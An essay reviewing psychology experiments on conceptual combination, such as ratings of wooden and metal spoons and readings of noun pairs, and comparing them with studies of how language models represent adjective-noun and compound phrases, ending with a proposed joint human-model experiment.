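
McCoy and colleagues compare the similarity effect in GPT-J with the way people interpret an adjective differently depending on its noun. Psychologists call it conceptual combination when people form one meaning from two or more concepts. Early theorists faced the question of whether "brown" does the same thing to every noun, which is much like the question about relations in language models.

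### An adjective as a fixed rule

In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) proposed the selective modification model. It represents a concept such as apple as a prototype, a list of the properties that apples usually have. These properties are values of attributes such as colour, shape and texture. Each value has votes, which reflect how common and how noticeable it is. Each attribute has a weight, called its diagnosticity, which measures how well it distinguishes the concept from contrasting ones. In their example, apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and the weights are 1 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 0.25 for texture.

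When "brown" modifies "apple", all the colour votes move to brown and the weight of colour goes up. Shape and texture stay as they were. Smith and colleagues don't write the shift of votes as a matrix, but it is one. With the votes for red, green, brown and round in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 25 \\ 5 \\ 0 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 30 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix}$$

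The same matrix would work for bananas, so an adjective in this model behaves like a relation with one fixed linear map.

The model also predicts how typical an object seems. For each attribute $i$, it counts the votes that the object and the prototype share, subtracts the votes that only one of them has, and multiplies the result by the weight $w_i$:

$$\text{typicality} = \sum_i w_i \, (\text{shared}_i - \text{only in prototype}_i - \text{only in object}_i)$$

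A brown apple with 30 votes for brown and an ordinary shape and texture scores about −54 as an example of "apple", with $1 \times (0 - 30 - 30) = -60$ for colour and 6.25 for the rest. It scores about 66 as an example of "brown apple", where the weight of colour is doubled, with $2 \times 30 = 60$ for colour and again 6.25 for the rest. A red apple scores 21 as an apple and 66 as a red apple. The adjective raises the score by 120 for the brown apple and by 45 for the red one.

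People follow this pattern when they rate how typical an object is of a concept. They rate a red apple as more typical of "red apple" than of "apple", and the difference is larger for a brown apple rated against "brown apple" and "apple". An older theory, based on fuzzy sets, gave an object the lower of its scores for the two separate concepts, such as "brown" and "apple", so it could never rate a brown apple as more typical of "brown apple" than of "apple".

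To test the model with real data, Smith and colleagues asked 60 students to list properties of fruits and vegetables, and used the lists to set the votes and weights. Another 30 students rated how typical each item was of concepts such as "vegetable" and "red vegetable". The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70, and 0.88 for the four combinations with "vegetable". The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", but hardly any of the fruits were white or long, so there was little variation to predict.

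These correlations are a weak test of whether an adjective changes only one attribute. To fit the ratings, the model had to multiply the weight of the named attribute by 8.4 for vegetables and 4.2 for fruit. With colour weighted so heavily, a small change in taste or size would hardly affect the result. Smith and colleagues themselves had doubts about the assumption that only the named attribute changes. A brownish apple, for example, is usually more shrivelled and less sweet than a red one. They suggested that these other changes might be small or might come after the change in colour.

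### Wooden spoons and metal spoons

Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, looked for combinations in which these further changes are large. They gave each of 20 nouns two pairs of opposing adjectives. For "spoon", the pairs were large and small, and wooden and metal. One group of students rated how typical large and small spoons are of "wooden spoon" and "metal spoon". Another group rated how typical wooden and metal spoons are of "large spoon" and "small spoon". The experiment used data from 25 students.

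The first two rows of the table average the ratings of the two groups. The last two rows show the closest possible fit if size and material each have a fixed effect and the effects add up.

| Spoon | Wooden | Metal | Wooden minus metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, actual rating | 7.74 | 4.68 | +3.06 |
| Small, actual rating | 2.44 | 7.44 | −5.00 |
| Large, effects added | 5.73 | 6.70 | −0.97 |
| Small, effects added | 4.46 | 5.43 | −0.97 |

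Going from small to large raises the rating of a wooden spoon by 5.30 and lowers the rating of a metal one by 2.76, so the effect of size depends on the material. This is an interaction, like the product $xy$, whose slope in $x$ depends on $y$. Adding separate effects for size and material gives a rating that is wrong by about 2 points for each of the four combinations.

Students who rated spoons with no size given found metal ones more typical than wooden ones (7.54 against 4.77). According to the selective modification model, "large" affects only size, so metal spoons should also be more typical than wooden ones as large spoons, but they were less typical. Because the order reverses, stretching or squeezing the rating scale can't remove this interaction, as it can some others.

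At least one such reversal occurred for 19 of the 20 nouns. Medin and Shoben also derived six predictions about the order of the ratings for each noun. The ratings went against the model in 63% of these comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. But they had picked adjectives they expected to go together, such as "busy" and "paved" for streets. The experiment therefore shows that interactions exist and can be large, but not how common they are among ordinary phrases.

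Smith and colleagues replied that "wooden spoon" is a familiar phrase, so people may know from experience that wooden spoons are large without working it out from "wooden" and "spoon". *The role of instance retrieval in understanding complex concepts* takes up this idea and proposes that people judge large spoons by the ones they remember. If so, the ratings would still depend on size and material together, but they would reveal less about how people combine concepts to form a new meaning, since people would be remembering spoons instead.

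The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Medin and Shoben also think that people consult remembered examples. They doubt only that people store all the correlations in advance. For example, larger animals tend to live longer, but larger dogs die younger. A general rule linking size to lifespan would give the wrong answer for dogs, but someone who thinks of a few actual dogs could get it right.

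Memory for examples can't easily explain every new property that appears when people combine concepts. Wisniewski and Gentner (1991), in *On the Combinatorial Semantics of Noun Pairs*, describe an experiment by Gregory Murphy in which people judged "loses money" to be typical of an empty store, but not of stores or of empty things. People presumably infer this property from what they know about how stores make money.

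### Grey hair and grey clouds

In the spoon experiment, the adjective changes and the noun stays the same. Medin and Shoben then kept the adjectives the same and changed the noun, using 16 sets of three adjectives, each set paired with three nouns. For instance, they asked whether white hair and grey hair, grey hair and black hair, or white hair and black hair were the most similar pair. Each of the 46 students judged a given set of adjectives with only one of its nouns, so they couldn't compare their answers for hair and clouds.

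When asked which two hair colors were most similar, 73% of participants chose white and grey, and 27% chose grey and black. For clouds, 43% chose white and grey, and 57% chose grey and black. Medin and Shoben attribute the difference to causes, since hair turns grey and then white with age, while grey and black clouds both mean a storm.

This well-known example is weaker than it looks, because the percentages imply that only 14 students judged clouds and that they favoured grey and black by 8 to 6. Other cases are much clearer. When choosing the most similar pair from black, blue and green, 88% chose black and blue for shoes, while 87% chose blue and green for eyes. The noun shifted the choices by at least 20 percentage points in 13 of the 16 sets, and a statistical test on all the sets together shows that chance is very unlikely to explain the results.

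A modified version of the fixed rule might explain the results for metals. Brass and gold were the most popular pair for railings, and gold and silver for coins, perhaps because people compare metals by colour and price but give more weight to colour for railings and to price for coins. Medin and Shoben accept this for metals but argue that it can't explain the results for white, grey and black, which differ only in colour, unless one is free to invent a new dimension for every result. They also point out that people may be comparing more than colours. Someone who says that white and grey hair are alike may mean that both are signs of age.

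The same adjective can also make an object a worse fit for its category with one noun than with another. Nearly everyone agreed that straight bananas and straight boomerangs almost never occur. But when 14 students rated how well each would still belong to its category, from 0 to 10, straight bananas averaged 3.79 and straight boomerangs 1.14. A square cantaloupe averaged 2.36 and a square basketball 0.21. The difference was in the expected direction for 14 of 15 such pairs. Medin and Shoben suggest that the curve is more central to a boomerang because it makes the boomerang come back. These results are less of a problem for selective modification than the spoon results, since the model already allows an attribute to have different weights for different nouns.

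### Two nouns and two kinds of reading

Selective modification doesn't extend easily to pairs of nouns. Wisniewski and Gentner point out that a dog has a texture, a shape and a size, so if "dog" replaced those attributes of "house", a dog house would be furry and shaped like a dog. The role of the first noun also varies. A flower man sells flowers, a flower garden contains them, a flower painting depicts them and a flower necklace is made of them.

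Psychologists divide most interpretations of noun pairs into relational readings and property readings. In a relational reading, the two things are linked by a relation such as eating, so a robin snake might be a snake that eats robins. In a property reading, the second thing takes on a feature of the first, so a robin snake might be a snake with a red breast. A few interpretations are hybrids, such as a creature that is half robin and half snake.

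Edward Wisniewski argued in 1996 and 1997 that similar nouns invite property readings. In his 1996 study, similar pairs such as "whiskey beer" got property readings 72% of the time, compared with 48% for dissimilar pairs such as "pistol beer", as reported in *The role of salience in conceptual combination* (Bock and Clifton, 2000). To explain this, he proposed that people line up the two concepts and look for a difference on a dimension that both have. Coats and shirts both have a thickness, for example, so a coat shirt can be a thick shirt. A magazine and a shirt have fewer dimensions in common, so people are more likely to look for a relation between them.

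But the two sets of pairs were at opposite extremes of similarity. The similar nouns usually belonged to the same narrow category, such as clothes or drinks, while the dissimilar ones generally came from different categories, as in "mouse onion". The 24-point gap therefore doesn't show whether similarity matters for pairs in between.

Similarity also can't determine what a phrase means, because swapping two words changes the phrase's meaning but not how similar the words are. For example, swapping the words in "apartment dog", which is a kind of dog, gives "dog apartment", which is a kind of apartment. At most, similarity could influence which kind of interpretation people choose.

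Gagné and Shoben (1997) proposed that people interpret most two-noun phrases by finding a relation between the nouns. Their theory has 16 general relations, such as "located in", "made of" and "for", which compete to connect the two nouns. Which relation wins depends largely on how people have used the first noun before. In their data, 82% of the phrases that begin with "mountain" involve location, and only 1% involve "made of". The theory therefore predicts that "mountain goat" is easier to understand than "mountain range". In a later version of the theory, property readings come from an additional relation, resemblance, which people try only when the others fail.

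In this theory, the meaning of the nouns matters less than their history. The first noun has the same effect on how available a relation is whatever noun follows it, so the two nouns do not interact. Gagné and Shoben found that response times depended on the history of the first noun but not on that of the second. Maguire, Devereux and colleagues object in *A Reanalysis of the CARIN Theory of Conceptual Combination* that the second noun must have some influence, because otherwise people would take "mountain range" to mean a range located on a mountain.

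Maguire and colleagues also classified 3,501 phrases from a large collection of British texts and concluded that Gagné and Shoben's frequencies were unrepresentative. Gagné and Shoben had paired 91 first nouns with 91 second nouns and kept the 3,239 phrases that made sense, whether or not anyone uses them, so an odd phrase such as "gas scandal" counted as much as "gas crisis". The British phrases were difficult to classify. Two raters agreed on the relation for only 68% of a sample, partly because some phrases are ambiguous. "Family activities", for example, could be activities that a family has, activities within a family or activities for families.

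### Similarity or a matching feature

Estes and Glucksberg (2000) explained property readings differently. The first noun needs a prominent feature, and the second needs a dimension to which that feature is relevant. Feathers are known for being light, and weight matters for luggage, so people read "feather luggage" as light luggage. Weight doesn't matter for storage, so people are unlikely to read "feather storage" this way.

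Bock and Clifton used only pairs with low similarity. When the feature and the dimension matched, 79% of interpretations were property readings, compared with 23% when only the first noun met its condition and 16% when only the second did. The 79% is higher than the figure for Wisniewski's similar pairs, so similarity can't be necessary for property readings.

Estes and Glucksberg didn't test pairs in which both conditions fail, but their results still imply an interaction in the percentages. If the two conditions made separate contributions that simply added up, the share for those pairs would have to be

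$$23 + 16 - 79 = -40\%$$

which is impossible. Unlike the reversal for spoons, this interaction depends on the scale. If one adds the effects on the log-odds scale, the missing share comes out at about 1.5%, which is possible, though very low.

Bock and Clifton thought that a prominent feature might be enough even without a matching dimension. They asked 60 students to list the features of 320 animals, plants and objects, and selected 80 words, some with one feature that many people named (zebras have stripes) and some with none. They paired these words at random, living things with living things and objects with objects. Another 48 students interpreted the pairs, and each also rated the similarity of pairs that other students had interpreted.

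When the first noun had a prominent feature, 40% of interpretations were property readings, and 68% of those used the prominent feature. When it had none, 29% were property readings. Pairs of living things also got more property readings than pairs of objects (42% against 27%). The nouns were paired at random and the feature was seldom relevant to a dimension that people associate with the second noun, so property readings don't always need a close match. A conflict can still block a reading. For example, although knives are known for being sharp, hardly anyone would expect a "knife carpet" to be sharp.

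A prominent feature of the second noun didn't affect the share of property readings, but it sometimes led people to reverse the nouns' roles. Some took a carrot zebra to be a striped carrot, even though English grammar makes it a kind of zebra. Bock and Clifton found such errors in 7% to 16% of interpretations, depending on the type of pair.

Similarity made no difference in this experiment. Its correlation with the share of property readings was −0.06 across all 157 pairs, a large enough sample to make a correlation much above 0.1 unlikely for pairs of this kind. But the random pairing produced few pairs of very similar nouns, and the average similarity rating was only 2.64 out of 7. Bock and Clifton conclude that similarity may matter only at the extremes, which would reconcile their result with Wisniewski's.

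People can also switch readings when the nouns stay the same. Hampton, Francis and Robson, in *Imagery and the Interpretation of Ambiguous Noun-Noun Combinations*, gave 40 students 25 pairs such as "ox rope", which could be a rope for oxen or a strong rope. Students told to write down the first meaning that came to mind averaged 12.6 relational readings and 8.0 property readings. Those told to take their time and picture each thing averaged 3.4 and 14.4. The similarity of an ox and a rope was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The result also counts against the idea that people turn to property readings only as a last resort, since the slower group could have used the same relations.

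The effect was much smaller when people chose between two given readings instead of writing their own. On a scale from 1 (the relational reading is more plausible) to 5 (the property reading is more plausible), the average was 2.86 under time pressure and 3.31 with imagery. Hampton and colleagues think that property readings take more effort because people have to recall what is distinctive about the first noun. In a relational reading, "box" can combine with "pencil" or "horse" through the same relation, whatever pencils and horses are like.

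### Whether the two kinds of reading are distinct

All these percentages depend on telling property readings from relational ones. Connell and Lynott, in *Interpretation and Representation*, question whether this can be done. One of their participants might say that a whale knife is a large knife for cutting up whales. That reading includes both a relation (the knife is for whales) and a property (it is large, as whales are). A single relation can also cover different cases. A stone wall and a stone lion are both made of stone, but the stone lion isn't a lion.

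They propose asking instead whether both things remain intact in the interpretation. If "octopus apartment" means an apartment where an octopus lives, the interpretation includes a whole octopus and a whole apartment, so they call it nondestructive. If it means an apartment with eight rooms, all that remains of the octopus is its number of arms, so the interpretation is destructive.

Connell and Lynott showed 27 new noun pairs to 18 people and measured how long they took to think of a meaning. Destructive interpretations took longer than nondestructive ones (p = 0.045), while property interpretations didn't take significantly longer than relational ones (p = 0.154). This is weak evidence for replacing the property and relational categories. Both tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test of the first difference would give a p-value of about 0.09. The two classifications also largely overlap,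 since 87% of destructive interpretations were property interpretations and 98% of nondestructive ones were relational. An experiment of this size can't show which classification is better when they differ on so few interpretations.

The experiment helps separate meaning from association. People were quicker to reject a pair as meaningless when its two words seldom occur near each other in text, but how often the words occur together did not affect how long people took to find a meaning. Association may therefore help people decide whether a phrase is worth interpreting, without supplying the interpretation.

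### Similarity between which concepts

Research has firmly established that meanings interact when people combine them, and the reversal for spoons is the clearest case. Nobody has shown that similarity governs the interaction. The dispute over noun pairs is about whether similarity affects which of two kinds of reading people choose, and even there a matching feature explains more than similarity does.

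The dispute and the GPT-J finding also concern different kinds of similarity. Wisniewski compared the two parts of one phrase, such as "whiskey" and "beer", which would correspond to comparing banana with yellow. McCoy and colleagues compared entities from different triplets, such as banana and lemon. The human counterpart of their finding would be that an adjective changes similar nouns in similar ways, and that its effect shifts gradually as the nouns become less alike.

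None of these experiments tested that, but one set of adjectives in the study by Medin and Shoben suggests that it won't always hold. Students judged white, grey and black bears as well as hair and clouds. Only 23% chose white and grey as the most similar pair for bears, compared with 73% for hair, even though a bear's colour is the colour of its fur. The answers for clouds were closer to those for hair than the answers for bears were. The groups were small, at 17 and 15 students. If the difference is real, the causes of the colours may explain it better than resemblance does, since people's hair goes white with age and polar bears are white all their lives.

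## Whether language models combine concepts as people do

McCoy and colleagues draw a parallel with how people use adjectives, but the two tasks differ. When GPT-J completes "A banana is coloured", it retrieves a fact that appeared many times in its training text. Conceptual combination, as *Flexibility in conceptual combinations* describes it, also works for phrases a person has never met, such as "robin eagle". "Wooden spoon" falls in between, because people who rate wooden spoons as large may be remembering spoons they have seen. A model could use different procedures to retrieve a colour and to combine concepts, so evidence about one task doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

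### Two meanings of "non-linear"

A relation in a language model is called "linear" if one affine map takes every subject to its object. "Non-linear" human ratings are usually ones in which the effects of the two parts aren't additive, and neither property implies the other.

Even if each relation maps subjects to answers with its own fixed matrix, the subject and the relation still interact. For example, changing the subject from lemon to banana alters the answer a lot if the question is about taste and hardly at all if it is about colour. McCoy and colleagues report that the map itself also varies between subjects of the same relation.

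In the other direction, plain addition of vectors can produce an interaction in ratings. Let

$$\text{large} = (1, 0), \quad \text{small} = (-1, 0), \quad \text{wooden} = (1, 1), \quad \text{metal} = (-1, 1), \quad \text{spoon} = (0, 2)$$

and let the vector for each phrase be the sum of its words. If the dot product of two phrases measures how typical one is of the other, the ratings are:

| | Wooden spoon (1, 3) | Metal spoon (−1, 3) |
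|---|---|---|
| Large spoon (1, 2) | 7 | 5 |
| Small spoon (−1, 2) | 5 | 7 |

This is the same kind of reversal that Medin and Shoben found in people's ratings, and it comes from adding word vectors alone. It occurs because a dot product multiplies each part of one phrase by each part of the other, and the vectors for "large" and "wooden" point partly in the same direction. That overlap doesn't depend on the noun, so the interaction, 7 − 5 − 5 + 7 = 4, stays the same if we replace "spoon" with any other vector.

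Addition predicts people's judgements of colour adjectives less well. If a phrase is the sum of its words, "black shoes" is as far from "blue shoes" as "black" is from "blue", and the same holds for eyes. Yet most people paired black with blue for shoes and blue with green for eyes. A real departure from addition would therefore show up in how an effect changes from noun to noun.

### How far addition goes

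Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested how well the vectors for two words predict the vector for their compound. They used 8,956 English compounds such as "bookstore" and "toothache", and took vectors from BERT and from three newer embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They compared six rules for combining the first word's vector $u$ with the second word's vector $v$. The simplest was $u + v$. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, in effect fits a matrix for each position:

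$$\hat w = Au + Bv + c$$

The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the real one.

| Embedding model | Addition | Ridge regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.932 |

Across the three newer models, ridge regression averages 0.868 and addition 0.772. BERT's high scores are misleading because its vectors are similar even for unrelated compounds. When Nagar and colleagues measured how clearly the predictions could be distinguished from random pairs of compounds, addition scored 0.289 for BERT and at least 0.819 for the others.

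Ridge regression is additive in that replacing "book" with "toy" changes the prediction by the same amount whatever the second word is. Two of the six rules let the words interact. One multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and its cosines were around zero or negative. The other, dilation, stretches one vector along the direction of the other and did no better than a weighted sum.

The neural network could also have learned interactions, and it did worse than ridge regression on all three newer models. But that may be only because its last hidden layer had 128 neurons, so its predictions could vary in at most 128 directions, while the vectors have between 768 and 3,072 numbers. Interactions could also account for some of what ridge regression misses, since a cosine of 0.868 leaves about a quarter of the real vector's squared length unexplained.

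The rules worked just as well on 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". With Mistral's vectors, ridge regression scored 0.925 on these, compared with 0.914 on real ones. Nagar and colleagues conclude that the additive structure comes from the models' architecture, not their training. That doesn't follow, because the models had been trained on "zoo" and "dough". An untrained network would be a better test. An invented compound also contains the spelling of both its words, which could make its vector resemble theirs even if the model doesn't combine their meanings.

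This comparison uses the model's own vector as the target, not human judgements, so a model that represented "ladybird" as a lady plus a bird would score well, even though a ladybird is a beetle. Addition also gives "houseboat" and "boathouse" the same vector, although they mean different things.

Older work does test linear combination against human judgements. *Understanding Karma Police* represents words as vectors based on which words occur together, and treats each modifier as a function from the noun's vector to the compound's. This function is usually a matrix, so it has the same form as an LRE without the constant. Measures calculated from the resulting vectors predicted how plausible people found both familiar and new compounds. A fixed map for each modifier can therefore predict at least one kind of human judgement about combinations.

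### Where the parts interact

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured an interaction inside language models directly. They took 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and averaged each word's hidden states separately for its two uses. They then split the average for word $i$ in class $c$ into four parts:

$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

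Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what "walk" has in both uses, $\beta_c$ is what all verbs share, and $\gamma_{ic}$ is what is left over for "walk" as a verb. If the parts added up, $\gamma$ would be zero. For the invented spoon ratings of 7 and 5, the same arithmetic gives a $\gamma$ of +1 or −1 in each cell. Houghton and colleagues estimated every part from two separate halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common, so that random variation between sentences wouldn't be mistaken for an interaction.

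In six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the interaction was almost absent in the first layer and grew to between 10% and 24% of this structure, while the word itself accounted for 66% to 85%. The interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%, when the researchers compared nouns used as subjects with the same nouns used as objects. In the largest Pythia model they tested, a classifier given only the interaction, with the word's own effect and the shared class effect removed, distinguished noun uses from verb uses 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

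In another experiment, they trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled how words and classes affected the next token. In some of these languages, the effects were purely additive, but networks with a nonlinear hidden layer developed an interaction anyway. It was tiny, with a median of 0.6% of the structure in the widest networks, but it was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The existence of an interaction is therefore less impressive, because any nonlinear network apparently develops some, even when the language has none.

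The shares in the pretrained models are much larger, so they probably reflect something about English. But the study crosses words with grammatical classes, and "walk" doesn't combine with "verb" the way "wooden" combines with "spoon". Houghton and colleagues also didn't compare the interactions with human ratings.

*Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, by Goodale and Mascarenhas, comes closer to the human experiments, though it tests BERT and other models of its generation. The meaning of "skilled" depends on the profession, since surgeons and carpenters are skilled at different things, but "French" means the same for both. Goodale and Mascarenhas put adjectives and professions into sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon", changed only the profession, and measured how much the adjective's final vector changed. It changed least for adjectives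 like "French", more for those like "tall", more still for those like "skilled", and most for those like "alleged". When they changed the person's name instead of the profession, the differences between these types of adjective disappeared.

They also trained two linear probes to predict the adjective's final vector, one from the adjective's initial vector alone and the other from the initial vectors of both the adjective and the noun. The table shows how much including the noun increased the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

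| What the adjective does | Example | Sentence model | BERT base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same thing to every noun | German | +0.045 | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Takes its standard from the noun | Tall | +0.060 | +0.017 | −0.005 |
| Takes an activity from the noun | Skilled | +0.093 | +0.024 | −0.004 |
| Casts doubt on the noun | Alleged | +0.113 | +0.025 | −0.007 |

The first two models show the predicted order, but the gains in BERT are small, and in RoBERTa the noun doesn't help at all. The result is clear only in the sentence model, which had extra training on pairs of paraphrases.

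A linear probe is also not well suited to detecting this interaction, because it adds the same contribution from "surgeon" to "skilled" and to "German". It can't represent a noun that matters for one adjective and not for the other. The evidence for an interaction is that adding the noun's contribution improves some predictions more than others. A probe with a term that multiplies the two vectors might find a larger effect.

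With artificial noun vectors matching no real word, the noun improved results only in the sentence model and only for the last two types, by about 0.02. In BERT, it made results worse for every type. BERT's treatment of "skilled" may therefore depend on the noun having appeared in its training data, whereas people can also interpret the adjective with unfamiliar nouns. Goodale and Mascarenhas compared the models with linguists' theories, not with ratings from ordinary speakers, and one of the theoretical predictions failed. If "fake" stretches the meaning of its noun, nouns should vary most after adjectives of that type, but they didn't.

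This experiment would not work unchanged on GPT-J. BERT processes a sentence in both directions, so "surgeon" can affect the hidden state of "skilled". GPT-J processes text from left to right, so any interaction between the two words would have to appear at the noun or later.

### Agreement with human judgements

People read "snowman" as "man made of snow" and not, for example, as "man for snow". Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025), in *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of how plausible such paraphrases are. They replaced compounds with the paraphrases and measured how much the vectors in BERT and Llama 2 13B changed. The more plausible people found a paraphrase, the less the vectors changed, so the vectors reflect something about which relation people have in mind.

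For new compounds, the match with human ratings was substantially weaker, and older models based on word co-occurrence did better than BERT and Llama. This weakens the parallel with people, because the meaning of a new compound has to be built. In *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?*, Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) likewise found that the models of the time had serious trouble extending an interpretation to a new compound with a similar meaning.

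Another study helps distinguish what a model builds by combining two nouns from what it already associates with each one. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, gave four small models either a whole compound ("It is a mountain stream") or its nouns in separate sentences, and averaged the vectors of the separated nouns. The average can't contain anything that arises only when the nouns appear together. In one test, they checked whether compounds with the same relation, such as "gas lamp" and "battery lamp", had similar vectors. This tendency was stronger when the nouns appeared together, but the correlation never rose above 0.21, the peak for Llama 3.2 3B.

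The other test used ratings from 34 people, who had judged how well each of 18 relations suited 60 compounds. A linear probe predicted these ratings from the vectors. For GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model, the probe did clearly better when the nouns had appeared together. For Llama and Phi-1, it did nearly as well with an average of the vectors for separately processed nouns, and Kendrick and colleagues suggest that these two models had learned in training which relations go with which words.

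Finally, one can ignore hidden states and ask models about the properties of a combination. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, compiled 12,315 examples, each with a phrase and a property. Some properties come from one of the parts, some emerge only in the combination (an apple on a toothpick is unstable), and some disappear (a rotten apple is no longer crisp). For a property that emerges, the score is

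$$E = \max(R_{\text{phrase}} - \max(R_{\text{noun}}, R_{\text{modifier}}),\; 0)$$

where each $R$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the thing has the property. The score for a property that disappears reverses the subtraction. GPT-4o supplied the values of $R$, and its ratings correlated at 0.85 with those of people. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Task | People | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4o, best of five | o1, best of five |
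|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a property that emerges | 49.2 | 40.8 | 43.5 | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Name a property that disappears | 58.6 | 55.5 | 68.4 | 72.4 | 78.9 |
| Make a phrase with a given emergent property | 38.0 | 20.4 | 32.6 | 38.9 | 49.7 |

People scored higher than both models on emergent properties, but the human scores come from only five students, with one to three on each test sheet. Song and colleagues report the best human result. When the models are also scored on the best of five attempts, both do better than the students on every task. On a separate task, GPT-4o correctly identified where a property came from 56% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It wrongly labelled 60% of the properties that came from one of the parts as emergent. These models are from 2024, so the gaps are weak evidence of what current models can do.

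A high $E$ isn't evidence that the noun and modifier interact. If each has a property to degree 0.4 and the phrase has it to degree 0.8, then $E$ is 0.4, even though the phrase's value is just the sum of the other two. And if "rotten" removes crispness from apples, carrots and biscuits alike, a fixed rule for "rotten" would account for the change. Song and colleagues show that models can produce the kinds of property that people do, but a model may reach the same answers in a different way from people.

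### A shared principle or a loose analogy

Two findings favour a shared principle. At least some models show more variation for "skilled" than for "French", as linguists' theories predict, and their vectors for compounds partly follow the relations that people find plausible. These similarities are more specific than one would expect from two unrelated systems that both happen to be nonlinear.

But models learn from text that people wrote. If that text describes wooden spoons as large, a model can learn the association without combining "wooden" and "spoon" as a person would. Agreement between models and people is also weakest for new compounds, where such associations are least useful.

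Finding interactions in both people and GPT-J is weak evidence about whether they share a principle, because we would expect interactions in both either way. Nonlinear networks develop them even when the language is additive, and additive vectors can produce them in ratings.

McCoy and colleagues' claim is also specifically about similarity, but neither the human experiments nor these studies of models test whether an adjective changes similar nouns in similar ways. For now, the parallel is best treated as a loose analogy, although it suggests an experiment.

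### A comparison that could decide it

The experiment would give the same phrases to people and to a model. Combining twenty adjectives with twenty nouns would make 400 phrases, including familiar ones such as "wooden spoon" and others that hardly anyone has written. Some of the nouns should be similar in meaning, such as spoon, ladle and fork. One group of people would rate the object each phrase describes on a few properties, such as size and price, and a separate group would rate how similar the nouns are.

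For each property, the researchers would split people's ratings into an effect of the adjective, an effect of the noun and an interaction $\gamma$, as Houghton and colleagues did with hidden states. They would do the same with the model's ratings on the same questions. If the two sets of interactions are unrelated, the parallel between people and the model fails at this first step.

A correlation between them has to be judged against the noise in both. If repeating the human ratings reproduces the interactions with a correlation of 0.6, and repeating the model's ratings with different wordings does so with a correlation of 0.9, the highest correlation one could expect between people and model is

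$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.73$$

An observed correlation of 0.37 would then be about half of what is possible.

The similarity principle also predicts which pairs interact most. If an adjective changes similar nouns in similar ways, one can estimate its interaction with a noun $n$ from its interactions with the other nouns, weighted by their similarity to $n$:

$$\hat\gamma_{an} = \frac{\sum_{n'} \text{sim}(n, n')\, \gamma_{an'}}{\sum_{n'} \text{sim}(n, n')}$$

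Suppose that "wooden" makes the rated size of a ladle 1.5 points larger than the separate effects imply, and that of a chair 0.5 points smaller. If a spoon has a similarity of 0.8 to a ladle and 0.2 to a chair, a wooden spoon should be rated 1.1 points larger than the separate effects imply (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5). These similarities have to come from people's ratings, because similarities computed from the model's hidden states could make the prediction succeed through general curvature. The test should include some nouns that are similar but differ in their causes, like human hair and bear fur. If predictions fail mainly for those nouns, knowledge of causes matters more than similarity.

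The researchers would connect these results to the recall of facts by estimating an LRE for size from single nouns and applying it to the model's hidden state for "wooden spoon". If recalling facts and combining concepts depend on the same principle, the LRE should differ most from the full model on the phrases where people's ratings show the largest interactions. This should hold even among phrases whose hidden states are equally far from those of the reference nouns, because otherwise general curvature could explain the differences.

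The unfamiliar phrases would show whether memory is responsible. A model that matches people on "wooden spoon" but not on phrases absent from its training text has probably learned facts about spoons. People who show large interactions only for familiar phrases are probably recalling facts too. The model and people would then be alike in how they recall things, which is not the similarity McCoy and colleagues had in mind.
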